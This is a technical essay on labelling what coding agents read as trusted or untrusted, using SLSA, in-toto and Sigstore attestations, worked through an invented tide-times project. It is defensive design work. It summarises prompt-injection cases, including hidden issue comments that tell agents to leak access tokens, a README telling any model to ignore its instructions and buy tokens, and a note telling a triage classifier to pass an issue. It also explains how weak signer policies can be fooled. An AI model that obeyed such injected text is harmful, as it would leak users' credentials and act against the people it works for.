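# Using SLSA, in-toto and Sigstore attestations as trust labels for coding agents

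## Background: trust labels for coding agents and signed statements about software

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project, edits its files and runs tools on a user's behalf. Much of what it reads comes from people the user has never met, and a few of them write text intended to take control of the agent. Information-flow control (IFC), a computer security technique, limits the damage such text can do by attaching a trust label to each piece of data and blocking actions that the labels do not permit. IFC works only if the labels are correct, so it needs a reliable source for them.

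Some software projects already publish attestations, which are signed, machine-readable statements about where software came from, who reviewed it or how a server built it. SLSA, in-toto and Sigstore are open specifications and tools for making and checking attestations. A coding agent could in principle use them to set its trust labels, but no deployed agent appears to do so.

### Prompt injection and the text an agent reads

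The example here is tidecast, an invented open-source project. It is a small Python program that prints the times of high and low tide for a harbour. Its two maintainers keep the code in a public GitHub repository. A user reports that the times are wrong by an hour on the day the clocks change, and one maintainer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent reads five things before it edits any code.

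| Input | What it contains | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| README | A description of tidecast and how to install it | The maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept |
| AGENTS.md, an instruction file for coding agents | Commands for running the tests, rules on code style | The same people |
| Issue comment | A stranger's theory of the bug, posted under the report | Anyone with a GitHub account |
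| Documentation of zonemath, a package that tidecast depends on | How to convert between time zones | Whoever can change or publish zonemath |
| Web page | An explanation of daylight saving rules | Whoever controls the site |

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program around the model gathers the user's request, source files, issues and error messages into a context window, the block of text that the model reads at one time. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md guide the whole session.

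In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in what a model reads to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. In tidecast, the stranger might end a plausible comment with an instruction to print the agent's environment variables, which often include access tokens, in a public reply. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that the context mixes instructions and data with no enforced boundary between them, so a stranger's comment can pass for a command or even for a maintainer's comment. Attackers can inject instructions more directly through an instruction file. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes an attack in which a user unknowingly downloads a malicious rule file, and the agent then replaces a legitimate dependency with a package the attacker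 chose.

To estimate how often people try this on GitHub, Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, scanned about 142.7 million public issues, pull requests (proposed changes) and comments for text that GitHub does not display but that an agent receives in the raw file. They confirmed 2,281 items with hidden text aimed at AI systems. Two thirds of the 2,281 came from projects coordinating their own agents, and only 43 were attacks, or one in 3.3 million items scanned. The attackers chose their targets with some care, since 24 of the 43 attacks addressed a specific agent that the project ran. One attack, posted to the repository of Google's Gemini CLI in July 2026, looked like an ordinary bug report but contained hidden instructions for the project's agent to copy a GitHub access token to a place from which later steps could leak it.

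These figures probably understate the problem, because the detector looked only for text inside HTML comments on these surfaces and ignored visible instructions. Nakibly and Babo's offline replay of the 43 attacks against five models was somewhat reassuring. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and no model complied after the researchers stripped out the HTML comments. Stripping comments is easy, but it doesn't remove malicious instructions from visible text. The better argument for labels is that no model is certain to resist an attack, and an attacker needs to succeed only once to obtain any credentials the agent holds. Jha and colleagues add that an agent that doesn't need approval for each step can push a flaw into shared systems before any person checks it.

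### Integrity labels and the lowest-label rule

An integrity label, or trust label, shows how far a system trusts the origin of a piece of data. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) start with two labels, trusted and untrusted. They also describe a more detailed version, in which the label is the set of people who could have written the data. For tidecast's README, that set is the maintainers and the contributors whose changes they accept, while for the issue comment it is everyone with a GitHub account.

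Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for developers, reduces the technique to three steps: label the data on entry, carry the labels over to anything derived from it, and check them before each tool call. Two rules do most of the work. Data derived from several inputs takes the lowest label among them, and a sensitive action requires a minimum label. With untrusted as 0 and trusted as 1, the rules are:

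```
label(result) = min(label(input 1), ..., label(input n))
allow an action only if label(context) >= minimum(action)
```

Suppose AGENTS.md has label 1, the issue comment has label 0, and installing a package requires a label of at least 1. The maintainer's request counts as trusted. An agent that has read only the request and AGENTS.md has a context label of 1, so it may install a package. When it opens the comment, its context label drops to min(1, 0) = 0. This is below the minimum, so the policy engine (the ordinary program that applies the rules) blocks the installation or asks a person. The agent may still take any action with a minimum of 0, such as reading another source file.

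Nothing the agent reads afterwards raises the label. If it next reads a trusted README, the label stays at min(0, 1) = 0. Asking a model to rewrite the comment does not raise the label either. *SPA* (2026), a design for IFC in long-running agents, treats a summary of a low-integrity email as low-integrity, which stops an attacker from using a summary to make untrusted text count as trusted.

The notation varies between authors. Costa and colleagues put "trusted" at the bottom of their ordering and take the least upper bound, whereas *APPA* (2026), another IFC design for agents, takes the minimum as above. Both give the same result. The idea is much older than language models. Lecture slides from Purdue University on Kenneth Biba's 1970s integrity model include a "low-water mark" policy, under which a reader's level drops to match whatever it has just read, if that is lower. The minimum also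 works with more than two labels, which is useful because SLSA grades the handling of source code in several levels.

The check ignores the comment's content, so an honest bug report lowers the context label exactly as a malicious one does. This makes IFC robust against attacks that nobody has seen before, but it is also the main complaint against it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the context label can quickly become too restrictive for useful work. Research systems such as FIDES and CaMeL address this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Another solution is endorsement, in which an authorised party deliberately raises an item's label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for such controlled exceptions because agents may legitimately need to follow external documentation. For tidecast, a maintainer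 might read the zonemath documentation and approve only that version for that task.

How much an agent can do therefore depends heavily on how finely its inputs are labeled, and current labels are coarse. Microsoft worked with GitHub on an optional feature of GitHub's server for agent tools that labels files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. Since tidecast is public, its README, its AGENTS.md and the stranger's comment all get the same label, and the agent can no longer take sensitive actions once it opens the first file. This is safe, but it doesn't distinguish the README, whose content two known people control, from comments, which anyone can post.

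### What a usable label needs

A label has to apply to the exact bytes that the agent reads. On GitHub, a person and an agent can see different text in the same issue, because the site hides HTML comments that the raw text includes. A maintainer who approves the page in a browser has not approved any hidden comments that the agent will receive. The text can also change over time. When Nakibly and Babo fetched their 43 attacks again in November 2026, eight had disappeared and someone had edited a ninth.

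The account that posted an item also doesn't reliably show who wrote its text, because GitHub copies a project's templates into new issues and pull requests. Of 13,141 items that the researchers' classifiers had confirmed, 60% contained only hidden text from a template, which the person posting the item had not written. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) similarly argues that marking an entire channel as trusted is too coarse when some of the people writing in it are not trusted. A check on bytes is easy to build, at least for files. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) stores a hash (a short value computed from a file's contents) for each file of agent instructions and aborts the installation if the fetched file has a different hash.

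The label must also be available at read time, because the lowest-label rule needs a value before the next tool call. If the attestation arrives an hour later, the agent may already have leaked a token. Finding attestations in time is a practical weakness of the existing formats. SLSA's *Software attestations* recommends a format for the statement and another for its signed wrapper, but the entry for where to store attestations and how to find them reads "TBD", so an agent cannot count on one standard place to look.

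The author of a text must not be able to set its label. Microsoft's guarantee depends on labels that an attacker cannot manipulate, and a label written in the text itself does not meet that condition. In July 2026 someone opened an issue in Microsoft's agent-framework repository and hid a note in it for the project's triage classifier, claiming that the issue had already passed review and ordering the classifier to let it through. Some projects take a similar risk with their own agents. Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers in 10 projects that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a bypassed check. Each was plain text that anyone able to comment could imitate. Nakibly and Babo did not test whether the programs that read these markers check who posted them, and they saw no real attack that copied one.

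Cryptography prevents forgery only if the attacker cannot reach the key. The system in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* stamps its list of installed files with a key that, by default, any process running as the same user can read. The stamp detects accidental damage, but a hostile process running as that user could forge it. The paper describes stronger signing, like Sigstore's, as an upgrade that its reference version does not yet include.

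Where evidence is missing, the label has to default to untrusted. The web page about daylight saving rules will have no attestation, and neither will most of what an agent reads. A more generous default would also let an attacker gain by deleting or blocking a statement. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that the usual signed wrapper exposes an edit but does not prevent deletion. APPA keeps a list of sources whose labels it has not yet resolved, and it is designed so that any check that passes with those labels missing would also pass once they were filled in.

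### What is inside an attestation

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that defines levels of protection for a project's source and builds and recommends attestation formats as evidence. in-toto is a framework for making and checking signed claims about the steps that produced a piece of software. Sigstore lets people and automated workflows sign with a login identity they already have. Its certificate service (Fulcio) and public log (Rekor) replace long-lived signing keys, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains. OpenSSF Scorecard, from the Open Source Security Foundation, runs automated checks of a repository's security practices and scores each from 0 to 10.

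SLSA uses the in-toto format for its attestations. A statement about one commit of tidecast, a commit being a fixed snapshot of the repository, would have this outline:

```
{
  "_type": "<identifier of the in-toto Statement v1 format>",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "tidecast",
      "digest": { "gitCommit": "<hash of the commit>" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "<identifier of the kind of claim>",
  "predicate": { <the claim itself> }
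}
```

The subject is the software artifact that the statement is about. Its digest is a hash of the artifact's contents, so in practice any change to the contents changes the digest. The predicate type identifies the kind of claim, for instance build provenance (where, how and from which source a server built a package). The predicate contains the details, such as the build server and the source repository. The whole statement goes in a signed envelope. SLSA recommends DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), which holds the statement and one or more signatures over it.

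A trust label relies mainly on the digest, which ties the claim to particular bytes. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, verifiers match subjects purely by digest and the name is optional, so calling a file AGENTS.md does not give it a valid attestation. If a statement covers a single file, an exact copy of that file in a hostile repository also matches, and an agent would have to check separately that the file is where the signer meant it to be. The specification also treats two sets of digests as matching if any one of their values agrees. It leaves the producer and the reader to settle which hash algorithms are acceptable, so a reader that accepts a weak algorithm weakens its own check.

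A Git commit is a convenient subject of a signed statement because Git computes its hash from the contents of every file in the snapshot. One statement about a tidecast commit therefore covers both the README and AGENTS.md, but not local copies that someone has since edited. It also doesn't cover the issue comment, which GitHub stores outside the repository's Git history.

### Who signed, what they claimed, and whether the text is harmless

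An agent that finds an attestation for tidecast's latest commit could ask who signed it, what the signer claimed, and whether the instructions in the files are safe to follow. The agent could easily mistake a good answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others.

Checking the signature and the identity behind it establishes who signed. According to Kainan and Hershman, a valid signature shows that a configured signer produced an unaltered payload, but not that the payload includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true. Their proposed attestation for commits that agents helped to write has an optional field for the names of human reviewers. If the field contains a maintainer's name, the signature proves that the signer put it there, but not that the maintainer read the change. The strength of the evidence for the review depends on how the signer knew about it, so a signer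 that enforced the review is preferable to one that was only told it happened.

An attestation does not claim that software is harmless. The SLSA specification excludes code quality from its scope, along with organisations that produce malicious software on purpose. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) likewise warns against treating SLSA, in-toto or Sigstore evidence as automatic proof of system safety or of human authority. For example, Nakibly and Babo found a hidden string in the README of a project called omron-subnet that decoded to an instruction for any language model to ignore its previous instructions and buy the project's tokens. The project's lead developer had put it there, so an attestation for that commit could have been genuine, with the right repository and the right signer.

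Integrity labels don't measure harm either, so this is a weaker objection to using attestations as labels than it seems. In the richer scheme of Costa and colleagues, an integrity label lists who could have written the text. Good source attestations could plausibly support a claim like that, for example that nothing entered tidecast's AGENTS.md without both maintainers' agreement. Someone still has to decide, separately from any signature, whether those two people may steer the agent.

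The existing tools were made to detect tampering, so that a person or a build system can accept or refuse a whole artifact. SLSA's guidance describes a package registry that rejects an upload not built from the official source, a download program that rejects a package from an unknown builder, and a company that wants to run the same code its staff reviewed. A coding agent has usually accepted the repository already. It has to determine which sentences in the repository are allowed to influence its next command, and the specifications have no field for that information.

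*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* describes the closest published design, in which the agent's owner issues a special attestation containing a digest, a single-use number, an expiry time and the issuer's identity. The paper reports no production system or measurements. To use the attestations that projects already publish, an agent would need a verifier policy (its own list of accepted signers, repositories, branches and levels) and a rule that turns a match into a label.

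## Checking who signed a statement with Sigstore

Suppose an agent finds a signed statement about the latest commit of tidecast. Before the agent relies on it, a verifier (ordinary software, not the model) must determine which account or automated workflow signed the statement and whether the user's verifier policy accepts that signer. Sigstore provides the evidence for both checks, but the user has to write the policy.

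### Signing with a short-lived key

Conventional signing needs a private key that someone must guard for years. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) notes that a stolen key casts doubt on everything it signed, and that most teams avoid the burden by not signing at all. Sigstore's alternative is called keyless signing, although it uses a key for a few minutes.

Suppose tidecast has a workflow, a script that GitHub runs on its own servers, which signs a statement about each new commit on the main branch. Signing takes four steps:

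1. The workflow requests a token from GitHub. The token uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard way for a login service to vouch for an identity, and GitHub signs it. The sample token that Lewis prints in *Understanding GitHub Artifact Attestations* includes the repository, the workflow file, the branch, the commit, and permanent numeric IDs for the repository and its owner.
2. The signing program creates a new key pair and sends the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate service. Fulcio checks GitHub's signature on the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's identity. The certificate is valid for ten minutes.
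3. The program signs the statement with the private key, then discards the key.
4. The program records the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which is a public append-only record in which later alteration can be detected. Rekor returns a proof that the log contains the entry.

A person can sign in the same way with a token from a browser login, and the certificate then contains an email address. Either way, the output is a bundle, which is a file with the signature, the certificate and the log proof. The project can store this file next to whatever it signed.

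Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) explains that even an attacker who knows every field of a token can't forge one without the login service's key. Stealing a token is easier. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes an attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, in which malicious code inside the release workflow read the token from memory and published packages under the project's real identity.

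The verifier has few cryptographic choices to make, and the harder choices concern identity. According to Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), most of Sigstore uses one signature method (ECDSA on the P-256 curve) and one hash function (SHA-256) by design.

### Checking the bundle

The verifier works through five checks, and a failure at any of them means that the statement cannot raise a label:

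1. **Digest.** The hash of what the agent is about to read matches the digest in the statement.
2. **Certificate chain.** Fulcio signed the certificate, and Fulcio's own certificate leads back to a root that the verifier already trusts.
3. **Signature.** The public key in the certificate verifies the signature on the statement.
4. **Log and time.** The log proof is valid, and the signing took place while the certificate was valid.
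5. **Signer.** The issuer (the login service) and the identity in the certificate match the verifier policy.

The fourth check needs a trusted source of time because the certificate has nearly always expired by the time anyone reads it. The older version of Rekor supplies a signed time with each entry, but the newer one doesn't, so signing programs get the time from a separate timestamp service, as Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains.

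Only the fifth check separates tidecast's maintainers from everyone else. Any GitHub user can obtain a genuine Fulcio certificate and a genuine log entry, so a stranger's statement about a hostile commit would pass the first four. Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool, therefore takes the expected signer as an argument. Sigstore's own demonstration happens to check a README:

```
cosign verify-blob --bundle sigstore.json \
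  --certificate-identity <expected identity> \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer <expected issuer> \
  --use-signed-timestamps README.md
```

The policy also has to specify the issuer, because an identity is only a string that some login service has vouched for. Two services could vouch for the same email address after very different checks.

Even when the signer is correct, some parts of the statement are less reliable than others. Lewis points out that GitHub's basic signing step runs on the same virtual machine as the project's other build steps, so a malicious step could take the private key and sign a false statement, but it could not change the certificate, which Fulcio signed. GitHub's verification command therefore compares the expected repository with the certificate's fields and doesn't need the statement's contents.

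A Sigstore certificate can show which workflow in which repository signed a statement, but it has no field for whether two people reviewed the commit. To rely on a claim about review, an agent needs a signer whose key the project's own code can't reach. Lewis describes one way to do this, using a reusable workflow that signs on a separate virtual machine.

### What a log entry proves

Rekor keeps its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure in which a single hash at the top depends on every entry. With four entries and a hash function H, the tree is:

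```
A = H(entry 1)   B = H(entry 2)   C = H(entry 3)   D = H(entry 4)
AB = H(A, B)     CD = H(C, D)
root = H(AB, CD)
```

Suppose tidecast's signature is entry 3. The inclusion proof consists of two hashes, D and AB, and comes with a root that Rekor has signed. The verifier then does the following:

```
C    = H(entry 3)      computed from the entry itself
CD   = H(C, D)         D comes from the proof
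root = H(AB, CD)       AB comes from the proof
accept if this root equals the signed root
```

If the two roots are equal, the log contains entry 3, because finding a different entry that led to the same root would require breaking the hash function. The verifier doesn't need entries 1, 2 and 4 themselves. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a billion entries contains only about 30 hashes.

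The same calculation exposes later tampering. If Rekor's operator rewrote entry 3 next year, C, CD and the root would all change, and anyone who had kept the old signed root could prove it. A dishonest operator might still show one version of the log to the agent and another to everyone else. The usual defence is to have independent witnesses check that each new root extends the previous one and then sign it too. Sigstore promised witnessing when it launched the second version of Rekor, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* lists it as a feature of that version.

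A valid proof does not show that the signer was entitled to sign. In September 2026 an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish a malicious release of an npm package, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the release's attestation is still in Sigstore's public log. Investigators could use the log to trace the release to the attacker's commit, but only after the release was published.

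An entry also doesn't show that anyone is monitoring the log. Sigstore expects software producers to run a monitor that looks for unexpected entries under their own identities. NVIDIA wanted to do this for a tool called AICR, but the older log can't be searched by certificate identity, so the scan had to read every entry and ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. The newer log serves entries in bulk, which made the scan about a hundred times faster and let a single worker keep up. Sigstore also publishes a searchable copy of the log for researchers, which should help with checking past entries. For a small project like tidecast, though, it is safest to assume that nobody would notice a false entry in time to protect an agent.

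### A loose rule and a strict rule

Suppose tidecast belongs to a GitHub account called harbour-tools, and its signing workflow is a file called attest.yml. Fulcio would record the workflow's identity as follows, with GitHub's web address in front:

```
harbour-tools/tidecast/.github/workflows/attest.yml@refs/heads/main
```

The parts are the owner, the repository, the workflow file and, after the @ sign, the branch. A user in a hurry might write a pattern in which an asterisk stands for any text, while a more careful user would copy the whole string:

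```
loose:   */tidecast/.github/workflows/*
strict:  harbour-tools/tidecast/.github/workflows/attest.yml@refs/heads/main
```

| Who runs the signing workflow | Identity in the certificate | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project, on its main branch | harbour-tools/tidecast/…/attest.yml@refs/heads/main | Accepts | Accepts |
| A stranger, in a copy of the repository | stranger/tidecast/…/attest.yml@refs/heads/main | Accepts | Rejects |
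| Someone who can push to side branches only | harbour-tools/tidecast/…/attest.yml@refs/heads/temp | Accepts | Rejects |

The stranger can attack for free by copying tidecast to their own account, adding hostile instructions to AGENTS.md, and editing the workflow to sign whatever they like. Fulcio issues a genuine certificate for the stranger's workflow, which satisfies the loose rule. If the agent then read the stranger's commit, for instance to review a proposed change, it would label the hostile AGENTS.md as trusted.

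The side-branch attack requires some access to the real repository, but protection on the main branch doesn't stop it. Attackers used it against Red Hat on 1 June 2026. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how they used a compromised maintainer account to push a counterfeit release workflow to throwaway branches and publish more than 30 npm packages containing a credential-stealing worm. npm's rule covered the workflow's filename but not its branch, so npm accepted the packages, which had valid provenance.

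Strict rules break more often. If tidecast's maintainers rename attest.yml, every new statement fails the check until users update their policies. A sample policy in SLSA's *Source* offers a compromise. It fixes the owner, repository and file of the signing workflow but allows any version number in the tag after the @ sign. This is reasonable as long as only trusted people can create such tags. Even the strict rule can't help if an attacker can push to main, because the attacker's workflow then has the expected identity.

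### SlugFest and reusable repository names

A strict rule made of names has another weakness, which is that names on GitHub can change owners. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, had overlooked this. Their findings, under the name SlugFest, became public in October 2026. ("Slug" is GitHub's term for the owner/repository string.)

The flaw was in trusted publishing, which lets a workflow publish a package without a stored password. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, a maintainer enters the names of the repository, its owner and the workflow file, and npm compares these with the token that GitHub issues to the workflow. An agent's identity rule would make much the same comparison, using the certificate instead of the token.

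Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* describes how an attacker could get permission to publish someone else's package. When a maintainer renamed, transferred or deleted a repository, its old name could become available. The attacker could then create a repository with that name and add a workflow with the expected filename. GitHub's token contained the permanent IDs of the repository and its owner, which would have revealed the switch, but npm did not check them. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that the attack worked only if the listed repository had never published a version of the package to npm.

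Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over 10 million downloads in total, and carried out the full attack on its own package. GitHub retires the names of some heavily copied repositories, but Bloom says it counted only names an attacker could claim. Nobody knows whether anyone used the flaw maliciously.

GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the workflow publishes successfully, and the first successful publication ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. This shortens the period in which npm relies on a name but doesn't remove it. Bloom says npm's equivalent feature for GitLab has the same weakness.

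Coding agents probably make such flaws more dangerous because they install many packages that nobody reviews. Bloom, a security company, estimates from its customers' data that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. This is the company's own estimate, so the exact number deserves some caution.

A package published through SlugFest also carries a valid attestation, which names the attacker's repository. That repository has the same name as the one the maintainer left behind, so an agent whose policy still listed the old name would accept the signer. The permanent IDs would differ. Fulcio copies much of GitHub's token into the certificate, and a policy should compare the IDs wherever the certificate includes them:

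```
issuer         = <GitHub's token service>
identity       = harbour-tools/tidecast/.github/workflows/attest.yml@refs/heads/main
repository ID  = <number recorded when the user approved tidecast>
owner ID       = <number recorded at the same time>
```

If the maintainers abandon harbour-tools and a stranger takes the name, the first two lines still match but the last two fail, so the stranger's files stay untrusted. The rule works only if the user originally approved the right repository.

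### Running the check inside an agent

An agent may read hundreds of files in a session and needs each label before its next tool call, so querying a public server every time would be too slow. The bundle format largely avoids these queries. NVIDIA notes that a bundle contains the log entry, its inclusion proof and the signed root, so a verifier with the right trusted keys can check it offline. The agent could fetch and check a commit's bundle when it downloads the repository, then apply the result to every unmodified file in that commit. For artifacts attested through GitHub's service, Lewis describes a lookup by digest, which at least gives the agent one place to search.

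A log outage therefore mainly affects signing. Sigstore aims for 99.5% availability on its public instance of Rekor, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. During an outage, tidecast's workflow might fail to log a statement about a new commit, and the agent should treat that commit as untrusted until the statement appears. The outage doesn't affect older commits with complete bundles.

A verifier can store the result of a signature check under the commit's hash, because the bytes of a given commit never change. It should discard the result when the user edits the policy, and it must refresh its trusted keys from time to time. Sigstore distributes these keys through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for delivering security files with expiry dates. Petrov (2026) used TUF for a private Sigstore installation because copying the trusted-root file to every environment by hand was inconvenient.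 An out-of-date copy could make a verifier reject valid statements or keep trusting a key that Sigstore has withdrawn.

The policy also has to specify which Sigstore instance it accepts. GitHub uses the public instance for public repositories and its own instance for private ones. GitHub's instance writes nothing to the public log, Rekor. This keeps the names of private repositories and workflows secret but leaves outsiders with no record to inspect. A verifier that requires a Rekor proof would reject every statement from GitHub's instance. Because tidecast is public, its policy should accept only the public instance and require the proof. A policy for a company's private code can accept GitHub's instance with a signed timestamp, but the company then relies on GitHub alone for the record.

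Rekor has two versions in production. Sigstore had planned to move signers to version 2 by default, but *Rekor evolution* announced that the public instance will keep version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future". The switch would break some client programs, as will the coming move to quantum-resistant signatures, and Sigstore hopes to minimize the disruption. Version 1 is in maintenance mode, according to its README, while version 2 is available to any project that opts in. NVIDIA's AICR already signs to version 2, so an agent's verifier should support both versions, as current releases of Sigstore's main client libraries do.

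Red Hat has experimented with signing "agent cards", the descriptions that AI agents present to one another. Its software blocks activation of a card whose bundle fails verification but allows a card with no bundle, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. That is sensible for a migration but unsafe for trust labels, which have to default to untrusted when evidence is missing. Red Hat's audit mode is more useful to copy. It runs every check and records the failures without blocking anything, which would let a user find out how much of their code has usable statements before relying on them.

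### Which signatures can support a label

Sigstore can sign almost anything, and the same checks apply to every signature. A signature's usefulness for a trust label depends on what it covers and what the signer could have known.

| Signature | What it covers | Usual signer | Use for a trust label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit signature | One commit and all its files | The author of the commit | Identifies who made the latest change |
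| Source VSA | One commit and all its files | A workflow or platform that checks the repository's rules | Can support a label for every file in the commit |
| Package attestation | One package archive | The workflow that built the package | Leads to a source commit, which needs evidence of its own |

Gitsign is a Sigstore tool that signs Git commits with a Fulcio certificate instead of a conventional key. The verifier checks for an expected email address and issuer, which are easier to maintain than a list that connects keys to people. With either method, the signature covers every file in the repository at that commit, but it doesn't show that the signer reviewed them all. If a maintainer fixes a typo in tidecast's README and signs the commit, the signature also covers AGENTS.md, which the maintainer may not have opened in months.

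To learn who could have written the text in AGENTS.md, an agent would have to check the signature on every commit that changed it. That could produce the list of possible writers that Costa and colleagues use as an integrity label, but only if the signed history is complete, which it often won't be. When GitHub squashes a proposed change into one commit, it signs the new commit itself, so the author's signature doesn't carry over. A commit signature also doesn't show that the project accepted the change, since a stranger can sign commits in their own copy of tidecast.

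When the agent reads the zonemath documentation from the installed package, the package's attestation can show which workflow built the package and from which commit, but not whether anyone reviewed that commit. Attackers have published malicious packages with valid provenance. The documentation should therefore get its trust label from the evidence about zonemath's source, if there is any.

The source VSA (verification summary attestation) is the most promising of these for files in a repository. Its signer checks how a change reached the branch and summarises the result as a SLSA source level. SLSA's sample policy trusts a workflow that is in SLSA's own repository and isn't specific to any one project, so as well as checking the signer's identity, the verifier must compare the repository and branch in the VSA with the ones it expects. Otherwise an attacker could present a genuine VSA for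 a repository of their own.

The same sample policy sets a maximum level for each signer. One source control system claims to meet Level 3, but the verifier trusts it only up to Level 2. An agent could use a cap like this to accept a signer's claims about basic version control while ignoring its claims about stronger controls. For tidecast, the user might cap a new and little-known signing service at Level 2 until they had reason to believe it enforces the controls it reports.

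## Reading SLSA source levels and two-party review from a repository

After a verifier accepts the signer of a source VSA, it can read the source level. For a trust label, the level matters only as far as it limits who could have put text into the files. The four levels differ greatly in how much they limit this, and the highest has gaps that matter more to a coding agent than to a build system.

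### What each source level claims

Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification, released on 24 November 2025, added the source levels. Version 1.0 had covered only builds. Most of the source requirements apply to the source control system (SCS), the platform or set of services that hosts a repository and enforces its rules. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Source level | Main requirement | What a reader can infer about the text |
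|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project uses a version control system | The snapshot is fixed, but anyone could have written it |
| 2 | The SCS preserves the branch's history and issues source provenance for each new revision | Which logged-in account made each change since the project adopted the level |
| 3 | The SCS continuously enforces the project's own technical controls on the branch | Each change since then passed those controls, whatever they are |
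| 4 | Two trusted persons agree to every change on a protected branch | No single person could have changed the text since then |

Level 1 is nearly useless for a trust label, since a stranger's hostile repository can meet it. Level 2 is more useful because the SCS records the account that actually made the change. A Git commit alone can carry any author and any date, as a developer with the username ppkarwasz pointed out when explaining source attestations to colleagues at Apache Commons (a set of Java libraries). The Level 2 record helps to trace a hostile sentence afterwards, but it doesn't stop one person from adding it.

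Level 3 is easy to overestimate because it doesn't require code review. The project chooses its own controls, which might consist only of a rule that the tests must pass. One maintainer, or a thief using that maintainer's account, could therefore add a hostile paragraph to AGENTS.md without anyone else's review, and a Level 3 statement about tidecast could still be true. SLSA's own material can make this unclear, as an example that SLSA (2025) drafted for a blog post lists mandatory code review among the controls of a Level 3 project.

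A source VSA can list individual controls as extra properties, such as ORG_SOURCE_STATIC_ANALYSIS. The project defines what each of these properties means, so an agent can use one only if the user has read the project's explanation. Their names must start with ORG_SOURCE_, which stops a project from inventing a property that looks like an official level.

### The two-party rule at Level 4

Suppose tidecast's two maintainers are called Ada and Ben. Under SLSA's rule, two or more trusted persons must agree to a change before it enters a protected branch. A trusted person is a human whom the project has authorised to propose and approve changes. Ada and Ben qualify, and the stranger who commented on the bug does not. The rule accepts two combinations:

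- One trusted person uploads the change and a different trusted person reviews it. If Ada writes a fix, Ben has to approve it.
- Two different trusted persons review the change. If the stranger writes the fix, both Ada and Ben have to approve it.

The approval must cover the final revision. If Ben approves Ada's fix and she then adds a line, he must review that line too. Approval is also specific to a context, such as one repository and branch, so a change that Ada and Ben approved for an experimental branch needs another review before it enters main. The specification makes an exception for well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a release branch. The SCS must also clearly show reviewers what would result from accepting a change.

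A project may permanently exempt a trusted robot from review. SLSA defines a trusted robot as automation that the project has authorised for explicitly defined contexts, and whose identity and code no single person can influence. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes dependency updates, and bots that move code from one repository to another.

Import bots are a problem for trust labels. If tidecast used one to copy documentation from zonemath, text that neither maintainer had read could enter a Level 4 branch. The definition restricts who can influence the robot's code but not who wrote the text it copies. SLSA's guide to threats is stricter and recommends two-person review even for changes that robots write. A source VSA has no standard field for these exceptions, so a user would have to look for them in the source provenance or the project's documentation.

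### Checking a source VSA for tidecast

A source VSA for tidecast's latest commit might contain the following, with the layout simplified and the commit hash shortened:

```
digest               gitCommit: 7c1e...
sourceRefs           refs/heads/main
verifier id          <identifier of the service that assessed the commit>
resourceUri          <address of harbour-tools/tidecast>
timeVerified         2026-10-05, 08:12 UTC
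verificationResult   PASSED
verifiedLevels       SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_4
```

The verifier first checks the signature and the certificate, then confirms that the statement is a verification summary. SLSA's instructions then call for comparing six fields with expected values, and each comparison blocks a different substitution.

| Field | Expected value for tidecast | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
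| Verifier | The service that the user accepts, paired with the right signer | Another service made a false claim |
| Digest | The commit that the agent has downloaded | The statement is about another revision |
| Result | PASSED | The revision failed the project's policy |
| Repository | harbour-tools/tidecast | The statement is about an attacker's repository |
| Branch | refs/heads/main | The revision came from an experimental branch |
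| Level | The minimum that the user requires, or higher | The expected controls were not in force |

The repository check is necessary even when the digest matches, because copying a repository also copies its commits. A stranger could copy tidecast, set lax rules in the copy and obtain a genuine statement about an identical commit, but that statement would describe the stranger's rules. The repository field contains a name, so it is still worth checking the permanent repository IDs in the certificate.

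SLSA recommends the branch field but doesn't require it, and the list of branches may be incomplete. If main is missing, the verifier can't determine whether the commit never reached main or the issuer left it out, so it should treat the commit as untrusted. The field also records where the branches pointed when the issuer made the statement, so a commit from last year that was once the tip of main would still pass. That is acceptable for an integrity label, since time doesn't change who could have written the old text, but the label doesn't show that the old code is still safe to run.

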